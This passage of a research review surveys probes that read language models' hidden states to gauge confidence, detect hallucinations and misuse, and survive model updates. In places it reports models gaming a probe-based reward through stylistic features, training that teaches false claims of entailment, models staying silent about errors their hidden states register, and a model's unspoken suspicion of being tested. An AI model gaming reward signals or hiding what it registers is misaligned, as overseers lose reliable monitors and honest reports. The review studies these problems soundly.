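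*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt, and criticises most benchmarks for using only one wording. Some of the gap between a probe and a stated number could therefore come from a poor prompt. Models' ordinary phrasing is not very informative either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a measure of how well the firmness of a model's claims matches how consistently it repeats them. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation.

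### Probes and stated numbers on the same answers

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared the two directly in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets, ten times per question, and was supposed to end each response with a confidence from 1 to 100. A linear probe read the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. The researchers had trained it only on TriviaQA. Qwen gave a usable confidence in 98% of its responses on TriviaQA but only 72% on NQ-open, and the figures for stated confidence leave out the rest. Its results were:

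| Question set | Answers right | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On SimpleQA, the model was right about 7% of the time while stating an average confidence of roughly 70%.

This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA labels to rescale the stated confidence, its ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's. On the other three datasets, its ECE still averaged 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. The probe also ranked answers better, and rescaling can't change the ranking. The probe's AUROC was 0.913 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 on NQ-open, compared with 0.812 and 0.705 for stated confidence.

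Most of the probe's advantage came from identifying which questions the model could answer. When Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65.

### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

A model's stated confidence could be a noisy version of what a probe reads, or it could come from somewhere else in the hidden state. Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. One prompt asked a model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence. Another asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem, but not to solve it. They trained one probe on hidden states from the first prompt to predict how often the model got each problem right in 50 attempts, and another on hidden states from the second prompt to predict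 its stated confidence.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The overlap between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in the model's hidden-state space typically overlap by about 0.02, so the probes' directions were nearly unrelated.

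Ying and colleagues showed that probes with nearly perpendicular directions can still rank answers alike, so a small overlap can be misleading. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a more convincing test. They removed from the hidden states the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and retrained the confidence probe, which kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. The two sets of directions weren't completely independent, though, since their most closely related combinations had a correlation of up to 0.40.

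Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. Their evidence doesn't establish that the model knows this, because their probe could have been detecting how difficult the problem was.

Miao and Ungar also calculated the difference between the average hidden states for high and low confidence, and compared it with the difference for high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, the overlap between the two differences was as high as +0.26. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the overlap fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be wrong. The prompt asked for the rating first, and they report taking the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem might be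 enough to cause the change.

### Errors that models pass over in silence

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied mistakes already in a model's context. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps each and replaced one step's answer with a wrong one, for instance by adding 3 and 3 where the problem called for multiplying them. The model then had to continue from the wrong result.

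Goel and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one both with and without extended reasoning. In all five set-ups, a linear probe distinguished altered contexts from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best measure of output confidence reached between 0.57 and 0.69. The models' text gave almost no sign that the context had been altered. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 responses. Goel and colleagues also report that when they asked for a confidence score, the answers collapsed to two values with similar error rates, but they give no figures for this.

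When Goel and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens before the first layer had processed them, a probe on this average still had an AUROC of about 0.91, although the vectors at that stage show only which tokens the text contains. Much of the difference between altered and unaltered problems must therefore have been visible in the words and numbers themselves, without any checking of the arithmetic, which makes the probe's success less impressive. However, the probe also detected kinds of error that were missing from its training data, with AUROCs above 0.91, so it hadn't just memorised one kind of alteration.

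The same probe could not predict whether an altered step would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This is weak evidence about what the hidden states contain, because the researchers had trained the probe to recognise altered contexts, and every context in this test was altered. A probe trained on the final outcomes might have done better. Failures caused by the alteration may also have been rare, since Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning solved 29% of the unaltered problems and 28% of the altered ones.

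These models left out something that a simple classifier could detect in their hidden states. But noticing an odd step in a text they are given is a different task from judging their own answers.

### Confidence as willingness to commit

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. In the experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

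In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For ratings on a scale of verbal labels, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice. Output confidence did not consistently predict one better than the other.

A gap of this kind can occur even when a model is perfectly calibrated, so it doesn't prove that stated confidence is a poor guide to the truth. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the rest, is right exactly that often, and withholds every answer in the second group. Its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, a gap of 0.26.

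To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that output confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness at about chance level, with a median of 0.49. So stated confidence seems to contain a component that affects what the model does with an answer but has little to do with whether the answer is right. This interpretation assumes that output confidence is a good measure of the evidence for an answer. That is less certain for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than output confidence did in four of seven comparisons.

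Kumaran also trained linear probes on the hidden state just after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, before the model was told it could withhold the answer. The probes predicted whether it later did so with an AUROC of about 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the model computes its own choice, while correctness depends on facts outside the model. Two kinds of stated confidence combined with output confidence predicted correctness about as well as the probes, so at this position the probes found little information about correctness that wasn't already available from the model's outputs.

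### How a report can have a real cause and still omit information

The finding that stated confidence draws on a stored evaluation may seem to conflict with the finding that it misses what probes detect. An invented example shows why both can be true. Suppose a hidden state records whether a name is familiar and whether the question asks for a kind of fact that the model usually gets right. The four combinations are equally common, and the model bases its stated confidence only on the name:

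| Familiar name? | Reliable kind of fact? | Answers right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 80% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 30% |
| No | No | 10% | 30% |

If a researcher patched the familiarity signal from one run into another, the model's stated confidence would change whenever that signal differed between the runs. The researcher would correctly conclude that stated confidence has an internal cause. Stated confidence would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe that used both signals would reach 0.80.

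In this example, the directions for confidence and accuracy still have an overlap of 0.71 because both use the familiarity signal. Miao and Ungar found a far more complete separation, perhaps because they set a different task. They used a small base model that rated its chances before attempting a problem, while Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on stored confidence had Gemma 3 27B rate an answer already in its context. Gemma's ratings contained a fair amount of information about correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.75 for the average log-probability of its answer's tokens.

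### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Miao and Ungar closed much of the gap by steering. For each question, a probe estimated how likely the model was to be right, and they added enough of the confidence direction to make the model state about that number. On a set of mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037. However, steering requires access to the hidden states, and anyone with that access could use the probe's score instead.

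Xi and colleagues instead used a probe during training, so that the finished model could state its confidence more accurately without one. They first had the reasoning version of Qwen3-14B write 20 responses to each question in a set from TriviaQA. The probe scored each response from the model's hidden state just before the answer. The researchers then replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged.

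In one example, the model was asked for the first British city to be a European City of Culture. It wrongly answered "York", with a confidence of 85. The probe scored the response 0.665, so the researchers changed 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and at the end.

Changing only the numbers can produce contradictions, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. A second language model therefore rated how well the wording matched the new number, and the researchers kept only responses with the top rating. They used 10,000 of these to train the base version of Qwen3-14B, giving extra weight to the tokens of the final confidence score. The finished model did not include the probe.

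| Stated confidence of | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other three sets | AUROC, other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Model trained without changing the numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Model trained on each question's actual success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Model trained on the probe's scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Model trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

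The second row shows that the new numbers caused the improvement, since the same training without them had little effect. The third row is more surprising, because the success rate over 20 attempts measured the model's ability more accurately than the probe's score did, yet was a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores because they depend on information in its hidden states. Success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden states don't reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question.

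A probe may not be essential, though. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final number directly on whether answers are right, had an ECE of 0.125 on the other three sets and a higher AUROC, 0.815. But when its responses also gave a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

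A model trained on a probe's scores also learns the probe's errors. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Xi and colleagues examined cases where the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. Average confidence remained high for every source, ranging from 0.65 to 0.89, with the probe at 0.67. A model trained this way would probably still be confident in misconceptions such as the claim that people use 10% of their brains.

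### What trained confidence tracks

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Trainable adapters altered each model's hidden states, and a linear probe read out the prediction.

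Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. Part of this improvement may come from using a probe instead of a written number.

The researchers then asked whether the predictions followed accuracy or just consistency, which they defined as:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

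H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Suppose the model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but the accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

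Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much the test questions differed from the training data. The arithmetic test questions came from a new category but closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical and general knowledge tests covered entirely new topics. Models trained on medical or general knowledge questions tracked consistency even when tested on arithmetic, so the reversal can't be explained on its own by arithmetic errors being easier to predict. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence also moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like the training data.

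The researchers compare a model tracking its own accuracy to an outside observer learning what someone is good at. After seeing enough arithmetic results, a model can learn that it usually fails at a certain kind of sum, even if it always gives the same wrong answer. That knowledge doesn't help it with questions about ophthalmology. A model can track the consistency of its answers on any question, which may be why the models learned to do this earlier in training and why the ability carried over to new subjects.

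This could also explain how Wang's probes detected some unanimous wrong answers about financial filings. If the probes had learned which calculations the model tends to get wrong, they would need new labels for each new kind of question.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Some researchers have tested more directly whether models can report on their own hidden states. Anthropic's concept-injection study, first published in 2025 and later as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), added the direction for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because the researchers knew what they had inserted, they could check the model's report.

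According to a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the insertions with almost no false alarms. The low rate of false alarms matters because a model that often claimed to notice something would sometimes be right by luck. The follow-up also describes work by Lederman and Mahowald on open models, which often noticed something unusual but made up what the concept was.

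Prompting can greatly change these reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to insertions rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Like the studies of confidence, this shows that a model's hidden states can contain information that its answers contradict.

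Noticing an inserted concept is very different from recognising a mistake. Anthropic's researchers suggest that models may have a mechanism that responds when hidden states differ from what the context would normally produce, but they found no evidence of a general ability to introspect. Such a mechanism could detect an inserted concept without assessing whether any answer is true. When a model repeats a misconception it has read many times, its hidden states may be exactly what the context normally produces, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

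## Evidence from use on whether probes are reliable tools

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks answers, but a developer has to decide whether to show each answer, withhold it, look it up or pass it to a person. How much a probe helps with that decision depends on how common errors are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether the probe keeps working when the inputs or the model change. Evidence from real use is scarce, and the most detailed account covers probes that detect something other than uncertainty.

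### How common errors are

Suppose a model makes 1,000 factual claims, of which 50 are false, and a detector flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. The best probes by Obeso and colleagues did about this well on long answers. The detector would flag 35 false claims and 95 true ones, so its precision would be 27% (35 of 130 flags).

If 200 of the claims were false, the same detector would flag 140 false claims and 80 true ones, and its precision would be 64%. In general, if e is the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that the detector catches, and f the share of true claims that it flags:

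precision = er / (er + (1 − e)f)

AUROC doesn't depend on e, so it can't show this difference. The formula also means that a detector's precision falls as the model makes fewer mistakes, even if the detector ranks claims as well as before.

False alarms add up over a long answer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, counted an average of about 64 checkable claims in each long answer from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. If all 64 were true, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about six of them. If the false alarms were independent, only about one such answer in 850 would have no flags. A developer who wanted to withhold every flagged answer, but no more than 10% of fully correct answers, would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% per claim.

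### What each mistake costs

The cost of each kind of mistake determines where to set the cut-off. The grading scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues starts from a confidence threshold and works out the penalty for a mistake, and a developer can reverse the calculation. If a right answer is worth one point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining is worth nothing, the system should decline when the probability p that its answer is wrong is high enough:

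p > 1/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the cut-off is a 50% chance of error. If it loses nine points, the cut-off is 10%. The same reasoning applies to sending claims to a reviewer, except that the loss from an unnecessary check replaces the value of a lost answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) connects a comparison of this kind to Chow's 1970 rule for answering or abstaining.

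Their experiments show why it helps to estimate the risk of each answer separately. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on school mathematics problems, with one reward for a right answer and another for "I don't know". Before this training, the model solved about 70% of the training problems, so declining gave a higher average reward than answering if the reward for declining was more than about 70% of the reward for a right answer. When the reward for declining was high enough, the model ended every run answering at most 20% of new problems, so it was declining many that it could probably have solved.

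A cut-off on p works only if the probe's scores are calibrated for the answers in question. Suppose a score is four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. An answer with that score has a 50% chance of being wrong if 20% of all answers are wrong, but only a 17% chance if 5% are. If a developer calibrated the probe on hard questions and then used it on easier ones, the system would therefore decline to answer too often. A team that reviews the 100 riskiest answers each day avoids this problem because it needs only the ranking.

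### What probes for misuse show about cost and long inputs

Google DeepMind uses probes in versions of Gemini that are open to the public. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes read the model's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They do not measure uncertainty, so their success is not evidence that probes can detect hallucinations. But the research does show that a probe takes little compute to run and can fail badly on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

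A probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that classified the same requests, because Gemini had already computed the hidden states. Kramár and colleagues compared accuracy using a weighted average of the error rates on nine sets of test inputs. The average was 2.6% for the probe they selected, 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is sensible when attacks are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can then produce more false alarms than detected attacks.

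They also combined the two methods. They used the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent the other requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these results was large. A similar system for factual questions could send answers with intermediate scores to a search engine. It would still let through any false answer that the probe rated as safe, including many confident errors.

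The long inputs were mostly computer code and could contain more than 900,000 tokens. The probes had seen only shorter ones in training, and their results depended on how they combined the scores of individual tokens:

| How the probe combined token scores | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 88% | 0% |
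| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 learned detectors | 0% | 82% |

A plain average fails because the harmless text dilutes the attack. Suppose each token in a 100-token attack scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the cut-off is 0. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

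Using the highest score has the opposite problem, because a longer input gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each window of text independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, an input with 1,000 windows will trigger at least one about 10% of the time, and an input with 100,000 windows almost always will.

Both problems could affect probes for hallucinations. A probe that averages its scores over a long report could miss one invented date, while one that uses the highest score could flag nearly every report. One solution is to train on long inputs, which reduced the share of attacks that an attention-weighted probe missed to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

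### Whether probes survive model updates

Developers often change a model after training a probe on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how 12 kinds of update affected linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Three were adapters for instruction-following, safety and privacy, and three more were the same adapters merged permanently into the model's weights. The last was a safety adapter trained on a quantised model.

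Duan left each probe unchanged and tested it on the updated model's hidden states. Across 2,520 combinations of probe and update, the results were:

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 2% | 0% |
| Adapter | 43% | 14% |
| Merged adapter | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

The type of probe mattered almost as much as the type of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detected personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Two of the privacy updates directly changed how the model handled personal information, which may partly explain the 57% figure. But the safety updates hardly affected the refusal probes, so training that targets a behaviour doesn't necessarily break a probe for it.

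The repair that used the fewest resources needed no new labels. Duan ran the original and updated models on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applied the unchanged probe to the mapped states. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method fixed all 111. Duan counted a probe as fixed if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70.

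That standard is lenient, but the typical results exceeded it. The privacy probes started with an AUROC of about 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15 after the updates, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. In a separate check, new probes trained with labels on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the loss. The updates had therefore moved the information to a different direction without removing it.

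Duan didn't test a probe for correctness or uncertainty, and the repair might not work as well for one. A request for someone's home address involves personal information whichever model reads it, but whether a question gets a correct answer depends on the model. If an update teaches a model where the engraver was born, the model now correctly answers a question it used to get wrong. Matching the old and new hidden states on unlabelled prompts can't reveal that change. After any further training, a developer would need to check some of the updated model's answers and test the probe on them.

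Bottman and Oblomkov report a more encouraging result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a reward that led it to claim that statements followed from a set of rules when they didn't. A linear probe fitted before this training could still identify which statements followed. The training changed all the model's weights, so even extensive changes don't always make a probe fail. But the prompt contained everything needed to solve each puzzle, whereas a model asked for an engraver's birthplace has to recall it.

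### Use against hallucinations

Obeso and colleagues ran the closest published test to live flagging, stopping a model's answer as soon as any token's probe score passed a cut-off. Meaningfully reducing hallucinations this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they judged their probes too unreliable for production.

As of October 2026, no developer seems to have published evidence that a probe for factual errors works in a live product, whether to flag claims or to decide when to search. System cards, developers' reports on new models, also don't seem to include any measure of factual uncertainty based on hidden states. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but they reported finding the model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, rather than uncertainty about facts. Developers may use such probes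 privately, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that they don't.

In the most developed public work, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3 12B. One probe found factual claims in the model's long answers, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward also depended on whether the text was readable and on topic.

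The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The reduction had three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims without any help from probes | 10 |
| Corrections and retractions in the text led to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fixed individual claims | 13 |

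Most of the reduction therefore required the probes to keep running after training. Using the probes to choose the best of 32 versions of each correction or retraction added only a little more. Part of the reduction did not depend on the new training. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections from the original model reduced later false claims by 24.9 percentage points.

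The probes still caught only 56 of every 100 hallucinations from the trained model. The model properly corrected about 12 of these, retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. The flags had a precision of 85%, but this might be lower for a model that makes fewer mistakes. For example, if 25% of the claims in the test were false, the same detector would have a precision of only about 47% on text where 5% were false.

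The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on standard tests also changed little. A greater concern is that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation. If Gemini made the same mistake in both, the probes could learn it and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which reduces this risk, but there seems to be no independent replication.

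Over the first 300 training steps, probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking each correction with Gemini and a web search. Probes also worked better than asking Gemma to rate its own corrections. When each method chose from 256 versions written by the untrained model, the probes' choices were successful almost 15 percentage points more often.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used a similar reward for systems that answer questions from supplied passages. They measured the size of the outputs from selected attention heads and trained a small network to predict from these numbers whether an answer was false. The reward was:

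reward = α × (match with the reference answer) − λ × (predicted risk)

Here α and λ set the weight of each part. On three models, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points lower than with the best competing system. The risk predictor was trained only on true and false answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions, so it's encouraging that its scores helped on a different task. But its inputs were the sizes of attention outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about probes on hidden states.

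In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target number. A linear probe predicted whether the model's solutions were correct with an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing the solution with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. But when the researchers used the probe's score as the training reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points because the model learned stylistic features that had correlated with correct answers.

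The two projects differ in several ways that could explain their results. Prasad and colleagues ran their probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training and also rewarded readable, relevant text. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a much smaller model, and their probe read the hidden states of the model they were training. They avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact arithmetic check, but no such check exists for most factual claims. More generally, training a model against a probe can make the probe's readings unreliable, as the online post *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns.

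### Cost, access and labels

For a developer who can use any method, the main differences are:

| Method | Access required | Extra computation per answer | Labelled answers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | None for ranking, some for calibration |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | None for ranking, some for calibration |
| Sampling | Text | Several more answers | None for ranking, some for calibration |
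| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Hundreds or thousands |

No method is the most accurate on every task. Probes have done best on long answers and on some confident errors. They have done less well on trivia and on questions unlike their training data, which sampling doesn't need.

A probe costs more than sampling to set up but less to run. If checking answers for a probe's training data costs $1 each for 2,500 answers, and drawing extra samples costs one cent per question, the probe becomes cheaper after 250,000 questions. If each update to the model requires another 500 checked answers, the probe has to handle a further 50,000 questions between updates to cover that cost.

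Starting with a probe trained on existing question sets may reduce the labeling needed at first, since Srey and colleagues found such probes competitive with ones trained on a small number of labels from the new task.

Access is a greater obstacle for everyone except the companies that build the leading models. Most of those models are closed, so customers receive text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. An outsider can still pass a closed model's answer through an open model and probe the open model, but this requires an extra model run.

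For the same reason, most public evidence about probes for errors comes from open models, usually with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The companies could test their largest models themselves, and the Gemini work shows that running probes at that scale is practical. It is unclear how well such probes would detect errors in the most capable models, which make fewer simple mistakes.

### How far to trust a probe in each use

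Ranking answers for review is the best-supported use of probes. In the example with 50 false claims among 1,000, a reviewer who checked the 130 claims that the detector flagged would find 35 false ones, compared with an average of six or seven among 130 claims chosen at random. A precision of 27% is therefore enough for a reviewer to find more than five times as many false claims with the same number of checks. The developer should still confirm that the probe ranks the product's own answers better than output confidence does, because output confidence requires no training data.

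The case for using a probe to decide when to abstain is weaker and depends on how much harm errors do. If the system withheld all 130 flagged claims, it would lose 95 true claims to avoid 35 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a true claim does good. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, the system would lose 80 true claims to avoid 140 false ones, so a ratio of 0.6 would be enough. Abstention makes most sense where errors are common or very harmful. Looking up flagged claims instead of withholding them would preserve more of the true ones, but a system that uses a probe this way still needs testing.

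Probes are not reliable enough to certify an answer as true. In the first example, 15 of the 870 unflagged claims are false, an error rate of 1.7% compared with 5% for all claims. But most of the confidence in an unflagged claim comes from the model already being right 95% of the time. If 200 of the claims were false, 60 of the 780 unflagged ones would be false, or 7.7%.

A stricter cut-off removes more errors, but even an unusually good probe misses some. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested their probe on arithmetic puzzles like those in its training data and kept only the highest-rated third of solutions, of which 0.8% were still wrong. Factual questions are harder because the errors that pass the cut-off are often the ones the model makes most confidently, such as the claim that people use 10% of their brains. If a claim has to be true, someone needs to check it against a source outside the model.
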